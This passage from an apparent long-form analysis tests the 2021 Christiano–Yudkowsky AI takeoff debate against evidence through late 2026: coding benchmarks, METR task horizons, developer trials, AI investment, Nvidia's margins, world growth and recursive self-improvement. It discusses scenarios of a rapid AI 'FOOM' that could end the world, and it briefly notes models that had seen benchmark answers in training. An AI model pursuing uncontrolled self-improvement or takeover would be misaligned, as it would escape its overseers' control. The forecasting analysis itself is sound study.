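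| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 94% |

OpenAI's 2021 results also bear on whether Codex came from nowhere. Tabnine, a coding assistant already available to programmers, solved under 3% of the HumanEval problems, so Codex was a huge jump over that product, as Yudkowsky said. But GPT-J, a free language model that volunteers had released a month earlier, solved about 12%. OpenAI's own Codex models solved 13% with 300 million parameters, 21% with 2.5 billion and 29% with 12 billion. These scores show the gradual improvement with size that Christiano described, and they were already in OpenAI's paper when he and Yudkowsky argued.

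Christiano was probably wrong that Codex was still not useful. In a 2022 trial by Microsoft and GitHub, programmers with Copilot built a simple web server in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes without it. That was a single small task, but according to Greenstein (2024), the earliest versions of Copilot also sped up intermediate programmers by 20% to 40%, mainly in widely used languages such as Python.

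SWE-bench scores overstate how much finished work AI can do. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after it found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

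In the September log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano suggested timing how long AI takes to go from doing the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000 one. Yudkowsky expected that time to be "pretty darned short". He also pointed out that a chess program plays the whole game, while Codex did only part of a programmer's job.

DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a middling contestant in programming competitions in February 2022. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. This progress took about three and a half years, much the same as in mathematics. But contest problems come with a complete description, while a $50,000-a-year programmer often has to find out what the customer wants. By late 2026, AI had not simply replaced most of these programmers.

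### How long a task AI can complete

METR, an evaluation group, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that agents can complete, a scale with no 100% ceiling. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In one form, the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

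tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's results for GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two numbers give b ≈ 0.8, so GPT-5 should succeed at about 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. The hours refer to human working time, and the AI itself may finish much sooner.

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she expected more than 100 hours.

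Going from two seconds to twelve hours in seven years takes a little over 14 doublings, or about one every six months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but he saw no very large jumps. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers found in November that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

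The horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at METR's recent rate of one doubling every four months. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks with measured human times. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to account for errors in the human times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. He could not test for the possible bias that METR may have used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks.

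The collection also consists mostly of work that a program can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deep generality, in Yudkowsky's sense, would presumably help most with this kind of work, so these results fit his view that AI can get very good at checkable tasks without it.

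The length of the tasks AI agents can do could rise smoothly and still reach a threshold where the size of the projects they can finish jumps. Cotra points out that debugging a failing test is hard to divide among several people, whereas a year-long project usually consists of many shorter jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage projects while others did the pieces, and together they could keep going on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. But she notes that agents have already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

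### AI's share of the code

In September 2021, Cotra asked whether coding models would double or even quadruple programmers' productivity before the end. She also asked whether pay for good hardware and software researchers would reach $20 million a year. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than that in the summer of 2025. The productivity question is harder to answer, partly because the most widely quoted evidence measures something else.

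Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2026 that it wrote three-quarters, with engineers reviewing it. Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the whole company.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make programmers less than twice as productive, rather than the ten times that figure might suggest. Its reason was that AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Programmers also spend much of their time deciding what to build and finding out why something broke. Newsroom America reported METR's estimate that, even at Anthropic, AI might be roughly doubling the pace of AI progress.

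*Let's talk about LLMs* applies an older argument by the computer scientist Fred Brooks to LLMs. Brooks distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out exactly what it should do, from accidental difficulty, such as awkward languages and tools. If accidental difficulty accounts for a fraction a of the work, removing all of it multiplies output by 1/(1 − a). Doubling output therefore requires a to be at least 50%, and a tenfold gain requires at least 90%. According to the essay, even a doubling is probably no longer available in many mature fields. The argument is persuasive for autocompletion but less so for agents that can also investigate bugs or propose designs, since those tasks are part of the essential work.

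### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

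A simple model shows how AI can slow people down and then become very useful without any jump in ability. Suppose that checking an AI's attempt takes 30% as long as doing the task, and that the programmer does the whole task by hand if the attempt is bad. If one attempt in five succeeds, each task takes 110% of the original time on average. If half succeed, it takes 80%, and if four in five succeed, it takes 50%, which doubles output. Beyond that, checking takes up most of the remaining time. Even a perfect AI would multiply output by only 3.3 unless people could check its work faster or trust it without checking.

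Yudkowsky had said that GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a car that can handle 99% of road situations but is worth almost nothing. The comparison fits coding assistants poorly because a programmer can discard a bad suggestion, whereas a car's mistake can cause a crash. An assistant that often fails can therefore still be worth paying for, which is a large part of why these tools could grow in value through many imperfect versions, as Christiano expected.

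METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The results probably understate the benefit, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR concluded that AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much.

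Asking programmers directly how much AI helps them also has problems, because faster work is not always more valuable. METR (2026) distinguished the two in a survey that May. A programmer who builds an extra chart in ten minutes instead of three hours is far faster at making charts, but may not have needed the chart. METR thinks measures of speed probably overstate gains in value for this reason, though they can also miss valuable work that nobody could have attempted before.

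Since hardly anyone wants to work without AI, METR has started comparing people who use different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that trains AI models, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made people 12% faster than they would be without AI, the total gain from Fable 5 would pass Cotra's doubling. But this was a small pilot, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure and improve by trial and error.

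## Investment, revenue and world output

Christiano's main forecast is that there will be a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the full version, which also covers other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Faster programming matters to this forecast only if similar gains spread through the whole economy.

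### Doubling times and growth rates

An economy that doubles every n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has not grown by 10% in any year since modern records began. China's output grew by an average of about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, but by only about 60% in total over its best four years.

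If an economy grows without interruption and doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same time. Christiano's forecast is therefore a real test only if the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Suppose growth begins at 3% a year and the growth rate doubles every two years. The world has its first year of 10% growth after about four years and completes a four-year doubling after about seven. The first one-year doubling starts some 20 months later, so the forecast is correct. If the growth rate instead doubles every year, the one-year doubling starts about five weeks before the four-year doubling ends, and the forecast is narrowly wrong. A "slow" takeoff can therefore go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in less than ten years.

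Yudkowsky disagreed with the forecast. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the first one-year doubling of world output, but he still expected no four-year doubling before it.

Christiano offered a year of 10% growth as an earlier marker. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year that only made up for a slump, such as a recovery from the pandemic. This was sensible, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own, though it was possible under his model.

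Christiano's forecast gives an order of events but no dates. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to it if the world began to end in 2025. Christiano answered that some of his underlying assumptions would then have failed, and that he would not have much confidence in the forecast. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore does not refute him, but if AI became able to take over the world next year, the earlier events in his forecast would not have had time to happen.

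### Why Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth

Yudkowsky wrote that growth would stay at 5% a year until everyone died. He thought 5% was the current rate, so he was not predicting faster growth. He and Christiano cleared up the misunderstanding later that night, when Christiano put the current rate at 3% or 4%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still uses the remark to illustrate its human-extinction scenario, alongside other people's forecasts of explosive growth.

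His two reasons were that world output is the sum of a huge number of things, and that most goods pass through several stages of production, each with its own bottleneck. A large improvement in one stage therefore changes the total very little. He told Shulman that Amazon could not ship ten times as much if its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to gain.

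Yudkowsky's other reason was that laws and slow institutions block most available improvements. If governments cared about doubling output, he argued, they could open their borders and let people build houses. Flawless translation software would not let anyone work abroad without a visa. Cars that could handle 99% of road situations would be very useful in a new city with fences around the roads and no human drivers, but nobody was building such a city. He found it quite plausible that output would double before AGI in a world that did such things.

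In his September log with colleagues, Christiano said he didn't understand why Yudkowsky kept bringing up houses and healthcare, since nobody expected those to grow first. He was thinking of the industry, already worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that makes computer chips, builds data centres, and produces the power equipment and factories they need. He thought AI could speed up that industry without a parliamentary vote. He wasn't much interested in whether ordinary people became better off during the transition or only afterwards.

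Cotra's examples also came from industries where regulators interfere little and the customer never sees the AI. Yudkowsky objected to her example of allocating work among Google's chips, because the savings soon reach a limit. Cotra answered that she had meant only that nobody had stopped this application, not that it would transform the economy by itself. Yudkowsky did concede that quadrupling the production of computing hardware would start to feel like part of a FOOM, even though world output would rise by only 7.5% if that production had been 2.5% of it.

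Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Tesla had given up on a more fully automated factory because the robots weren't good enough. Finance was worth more than $1 trillion. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and there were almost no rules about how companies write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice and serve many more clients. Shulman thought very capable chatbots alone could more than double output, even though whatever remains hard to automate tends to take up a growing share of spending.

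His figures also show why that would require progress in many sectors at once. American output was about $23 trillion in 2021, so software made up roughly 2% of it. If AI had made all software free to produce, it would have immediately saved about 2% of output, less than an ordinary year's growth. Yudkowsky similarly doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much.

Yudkowsky also complained that Shulman's list was a recipe that left out "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He said that someone reasoning this way in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would quickly build vaccine factories and sell doses without waiting for American regulators. Shulman replied that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of failure and foolishness, so extrapolations from them do too. He had lost a bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic,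 but won one that vaccines would arrive unusually fast.

### The signs they named in advance

On 21 September, the two men tried to describe events that would make each of them suspect that the other was right. They added several more over the next few days, in the log of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. The main economic ones were these:

| Sign | Named by | Would favour | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
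| A single AGI project passes $50 billion | Yudkowsky | Christiano, a little | Yes for companies, probably not for one model |
| Spending reaches $10 trillion | Yudkowsky | Christiano, strongly | No |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Yudkowsky | Christiano | No |
| AI looks very able but adds little value | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Partly |
| AI remains a small industry | Christiano | Yudkowsky | No |
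| AI can replace programmers, but few people invest in improving it | Christiano | Yudkowsky | No |
| AI could run factories that build factories, but hardly anyone uses it | Christiano | Yudkowsky | AI can't do this yet |

Yudkowsky guessed in hidden text that Christiano would name some shocking sum like $10 trillion. Christiano read it and said the figure was about what he had in mind for the whole effort of making transformative AI, including chip factories, data centres and research. Yudkowsky estimated that spending on this scale would favour Christiano's view by a factor of perhaps 20.

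Two days later, however, Yudkowsky described the same sum as the cost of training one model. This made it a much harder test than Christiano's forecasts implied. He had suggested $100 billion for a single model and called even that slightly high.

### Spending and revenue

Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold has been met if it refers to a company or a group of data centres. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, put xAI's Colossus 2 first, at 946 megawatts. Building a gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly $40 billion to $50 billion, mostly for chips, so that site alone nearly reaches the threshold. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) puts Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, or 18 times the threshold.

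No developer is known to have spent $50 billion on a single model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Developers use a data centre to train many models and to serve customers between training runs, so it's hard to say how much of its cost belongs to any one model.

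Industry spending is moving towards Christiano's figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion of capital in 2025 and planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, mainly for AI. If the total kept growing at that pace, they would spend another $10 trillion from 2026 through 2030, including about $4 trillion, or some 3% of world output, in 2030. Such growth may well stop sooner, because it depends on investors continuing to believe in the returns.

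On the first night, Christiano said that annual AI research spending would be in the trillions of dollars by the time things got crazy. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could imagine it only if AI had some hugely profitable use that officials couldn't block, such as a chatbot that talked millions of susceptible people out of their money. Spending is not yet that high, and much of it pays for running models, not for research. But most of the customers are buying help with ordinary work, especially programming, so spending has already come much closer to Christiano's prediction than Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

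Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. In 2021 Christiano said that no deep learning laboratory was close to paying for itself, so he thought his claims about economically important work couldn't be tested yet. Yudkowsky found this disappointing because he thought the world might end before they could be. Anthropic's results suggest that they can now be tested. An unexpected breakthrough by a small group in a valuable area should therefore now count more heavily against Christiano than AlphaGo did.

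Christiano had also expected huge growth in semiconductor manufacturing and fierce competition for its inputs, which is happening with memory chips. According to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026), the research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. The AI boom is already changing the prices of goods unrelated to AI, whereas Yudkowsky had remarked that Tesla and Bitcoin soared in value without much effect on housing or steel.

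Stock market values are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AI companies becoming worth tens of trillions of dollars before the end, and never got a direct answer. Early in 2026, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC were together worth nearly $20 trillion, but most of them also have large businesses that existed before the boom. High share prices also mainly reflect investors' hopes, and AI shares fell sharply that autumn.

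Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would gain more from the chips than they paid. The growth has clearly happened, but it is less certain whether the chips earn back their price, because companies are buying most of them for business they expect in the future.

### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's clearest mistake about the industry was about Nvidia. He predicted a move away from graphics chips and a fall in Nvidia's value relative to other companies exposed to AI. He thought Nvidia's chips sold for about ten times what they cost to make, and that this markup would not last. He argued that Nvidia's lead had never been worth much because it hadn't sold many chips for uses other than games, and that Google had quickly produced rival chips, called TPUs, that were nearly as good. He expected competitors to have more reason to catch up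 as AI grew.

Nvidia's revenue was $7.1 billion in the quarter to October 2021, and about 35% of that was net profit. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion five years later, with a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56%. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, rose from about 65% to 75% by early 2026, which means that, on average across the company, prices rose from about three times the cost of production to four times.

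The share price prediction did better at first. Christiano offered to bet that TSMC would outperform Nvidia, and said he especially liked the bet for the coming year. Over the next 12 months Nvidia fell by about 40% and TSMC by about a third, so he would have narrowly won. By early 2026, however, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the conversation and TSMC's about threefold. Yudkowsky made no prediction, so he gets no credit. Shulman was more careful than Christiano, saying only that other producers might topple Nvidia.

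Nvidia did face competition, and in October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. But demand grew so fast that Nvidia could sell nearly everything it made without cutting prices, and many programmers already depended on its software. Yudkowsky had called Nvidia's markup "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", and it has become more so. Christiano had said that once an industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars, it would be hard for anyone to pull ahead. Nvidia has stayed ahead in such an industry, though by improving its chips year after year rather than by a sudden leap.

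### Companion chatbots and self-driving cars

In the comments on the first log, Yudkowsky guessed that romantic companion chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI was allowed to drive freely on public roads. He thought they might already be earning that much in China. This prediction follows from his argument about regulation, since companies don't need a permit to sell such chatbots.

Neither seems to have clearly happened yet. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps would take in about $120 million in 2025. That leaves out people who use general chatbots for company. In a 2025 OpenAI study, about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships, personal reflection or role-play. The same share of OpenAI's roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue would add about $300 million. The total is less than half of Yudkowsky's $1 billion, though fast growth could have taken it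 past that figure in 2026 on this broad definition. He also imagined that after ten years companions might be a $100 billion industry and the subject of a moral panic. The panic has started, especially about teenagers, but the dedicated apps would have to grow about 800-fold to reach $100 billion by 2031.

Christiano said it was very likely that self-driving cars would be broadly deployed by the time anyone built an AI that could end the world. He gave no date, so he could still be right. Self-driving cars have made real progress but are not broadly deployed now. In February 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, while Uber arranges more than 250 million trips a week worldwide. Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has mapped and tested.

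Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to explain his own view. In his example, a company might have an AI that could drive a car anywhere, and the AI might end the world a few years before regulators approved the car. So far, Arizona, Texas and California have instead let driverless cars carry passengers while the technology was still limited to particular cities, and Waymo has spent years reducing its costs and dealing with unusual situations. This supports Shulman, who said in 2021 that regulators were keen on self-driving cars and that Waymo hadn't yet made them good enough.

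Some governments have behaved as Yudkowsky expected. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. But because rules vary from place to place, companies can start where the rules are most permissive and build a safety record, which makes a long period of no deployment followed by a sudden change less likely.

Yudkowsky told Shulman that if he were looking for a sudden economic improvement, he would look at "universal translators that finally work". He wouldn't be shocked if people used them widely, but he would be much more impressed if they helped people work abroad and raised world output. Language models now translate everyday speech and writing very well, often for free, and many phones can interpret a live conversation. But immigration rules are as strict as ever, so his scepticism about the economic consequences looks right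 on this point.

### World growth and productivity

World output is still growing at about 3% a year. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.3% growth for the year, close to the rates Christiano had quoted in 2021. There has been no year of 10% growth, and there is no sign in the figures that one is about to begin.

Scale partly explains this. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so AI would have to add about $1.2 trillion of output within a year to raise growth by one percentage point. Raising growth from 3% to 10% would take more than $8 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, or less than 0.06% of world output. The four technology companies' planned $240 billion increase in investment is larger, at 0.2%, but some of that money would otherwise have been invested elsewhere.

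The building boom has been easier to see in the United States. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Other economists replied that the contribution was much smaller, because many of the chips come from abroad and national accounts subtract imports. This objection doesn't apply to world output, since a chip that America imports from Taiwan counts as Taiwanese production. But the boom shows that companies are spending money on AI, and is little evidence of how productive AI makes everyone else.

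American output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. That is faster than the roughly 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000, and AI is only one possible cause. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

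Executives may not notice small gains, and official output figures leave out much of what people get from free software. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that AI tools were worth $97 billion to American users in 2024 beyond what they paid, which is still only about 0.3% of American output.

The survey supports Yudkowsky's argument about slow adoption better than his argument about legal barriers. Most of these companies don't need a regulator's permission to use a chatbot, and most had already tried AI. They had not reorganised their work around it, or it wasn't reliable enough to justify doing so. Yudkowsky had offered both explanations, so he can fairly count these results in his favour. Christiano had expected the adoption lag to shrink as AI improved, with weak systems taking years to spread and powerful ones taking very little time.

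Christiano's sign of AI that looks very able but adds little value is hard to judge. He acknowledged that it would take a lot of work to make precise, and nobody did that work. By November 2026 an AI proof had settled the Riemann hypothesis while world growth was much the same as before, which is a striking mismatch. But customers were paying one laboratory 12 times as much as a year earlier, and they presumably got something for it. His companion sign, that AI would remain a small industry, is much easier to judge and has plainly not appeared.

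Economists disagree about AI's future effect on growth almost as widely as the two men did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews several of their forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add a total of no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years. William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in past economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year, almost exactly Christiano's threshold, was at least a century away.

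The same review describes two ways in which growth could become explosive. AI might automate research, so that more output pays for more ideas, which raise output further. Or it might let machines replace workers. A company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, but if machines can do all the work, it can keep reinvesting what they produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are always doing so. The number of factories grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half. If most of the economy worked like that, output would easily double within Christiano's four years.

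*Explosive growth from AI automation* examined about a dozen arguments on both sides and gave about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, would occur by the end of the century. It found that many of the objections, including regulation, lacked the numbers needed to show they would be decisive. The same criticism applies to the 2021 argument, in which Yudkowsky never estimated how much growth regulation prevents.

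World growth can rise dramatically and still take a long time to meet Christiano's test. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, growth rises steadily from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. It passes 10% around 2036, but by 2045 output has still not doubled within any four-year period. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. At that rate, output would double in about two years and eight months.

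Output figures could also fail to show the start of a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares Christiano's economic definition with one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The two definitions can give different results if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone else can use it. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

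In 2021, Christiano had considered a similar scenario, in which AI took over AI research from people while earlier systems had hardly affected the physical economy. This was the fastest takeoff he found plausible. He thought it unlikely, "but at least coherent".

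## AI systems that do AI research

The scenario that Christiano called unlikely but coherent was an extreme case of a model he had described to Yudkowsky on their first night. In that model, AI helps a little with AI research, then a little more each year, until it reaches the crossover point, where it contributes as much as human researchers. After that, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI sooner. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, though some use the term only when no humans take part.

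### The crossover model

In his first debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave the pieces of the model in scattered messages. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a fairly steady rate, so that its output doubles about once a year.
2. AI's contribution to research grows along with everything else it does. When AI adds 10% to what people achieve, progress is only 1.1 times as fast, and few outsiders notice.
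3. At the crossover point AI adds as much as people do. Research now goes twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months.
4. By then the AI is twice as good at research, so the doubling after that takes three months, the next six weeks, and so on.

After the crossover, successive doublings take 6, 3, 1.5, … months, for a total of 12. The first ten, a thousandfold improvement, take all but the last nine hours of that year. No real process can double infinitely many times, so chips, slow experiments or physical limits must stop the sequence somewhere, but Christiano's forecast depends on the early doublings.

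Halving the time at each step is a simplification, because the human researchers keep working after the crossover. Suppose that A is AI's contribution as a multiple of theirs, that A would double yearly from human work alone, and that research speed is proportional to 1 + A. Then dA/dt = (ln 2) · A(1 + A), with time in years. The first three doublings after the crossover now take about 5.0, 3.2 and 1.8 months, and all the doublings together still take exactly one year. Under the same equation, AI's contribution takes about 26 months to rise from an eighth of the human one to equality, so anyone measuring the speed of research would have about two years to watch it increase before the crossover.

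Christiano expected a takeoff of about a year, not weeks. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, and not earlier, when doubling took a year. He allowed that a surge of human investment just before AI overtook people could shorten the first step, as when work on Go moved from a few individuals to a large laboratory.

In the sums, people and AI are interchangeable. Christiano thought it more likely that they would be good at different things, so that the two together would beat AI alone for some time. For example, an AI might run a hundred experiments overnight, while a person could see that ninety of them were pointless. A laboratory would then have no reason to have the AI improve itself alone, even if that were possible, because the mixed team would be faster. He therefore expected self-sufficient AI only after things were already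 "pretty crazy". He said in the September discussion that by the time AI-driven progress took over, making and researching hardware and software would probably be 10% to 20% of the economy.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky did not accept that "the speed of AI progress" meant anything definite. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. He had a rough feeling that something had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what. He also asked whether Christiano's condition would be met if a narrow AI laid out a better chip, and people with that chip then wrote papers in half the time. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field achieved twice as much, after accounting for practical bottlenecks.

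Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, though he predicted Yudkowsky wouldn't like this measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a similar one. It defines the "effective compute" gained between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older methods to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt them. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, is a fourfold gain.

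Effective compute can serve as the graph's vertical axis only if older methods could have reached the same capabilities at some scale. It works well for ordinary progress. But if Yudkowsky was right that even a quadrillion dollars would not take GPT-3 to a FOOM, the effective compute separating GPT-3 from a system that could FOOM would be infinite, so the measure would fail for the event he was worried about.

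His second objection was that feedback loops behave differently near a threshold, as the one in the atomic pile did. In his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", he gave a more concrete version. If someone puts together the parts of a general intelligence and it works, its owners can then make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster than a brain could. That may be more brainpower than went into designing it, so it can design something considerably better.

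In Christiano's equation, if A, AI's contribution to research, goes from almost nothing to 100 as fast as someone can buy chips, all the remaining doublings take about five days. The equation is consistent with both men's views. They disagreed about whether A can jump like that or has to pass slowly through 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

Yudkowsky thought the jump could come from a "weird powerful prototype". In that scenario, nobody would have used its predecessors to automate much research, because they were bad at it or big companies hadn't adopted them. Christiano found this unlikely because "it's all the same stuff". He thought anything that helps with general problem solving should also help with the things people already do with machine learning, including research.

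Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what people should see beforehand. Christiano's model requires a measurable speed-up in AI research that grows over years and comes from systems much like the ones on sale. A decisive system from a laboratory whose earlier models had barely helped its researchers would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky. So would a model that could carry on AI research without people when its rivals could not, even though they all performed about as well on familiar tests.

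### What Christiano did not expect to come first

On 21 September, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano replied that the only things he ruled out were ones that would themselves have caused such a doubling. He added straight away that "those can happen at the beginning of the 4 year doubling". Over the next 40 minutes he gave several examples:

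| Christiano's words | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| "prototypes of factories building factories in <2 years" | No |
| "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input" | Largely yes |
| "AI that can pass a competently administered turing test without being economically valuable" | No, since AI is valuable |
| "giant google-automating-google projects without big external economic impacts" | Partly |

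The last of these answered a slightly different question, about what would make him think he was living in the Eliezerverse.

Google provided an early test in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. An AI had saved resources in AI development, but a loop that returns 1% of what goes into it adds up to only 1.01 times the original. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that savings of this kind soon reach a limit.

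Later systems did more of the research themselves. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. People had picked the three from a larger batch. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent run unattended for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, these cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

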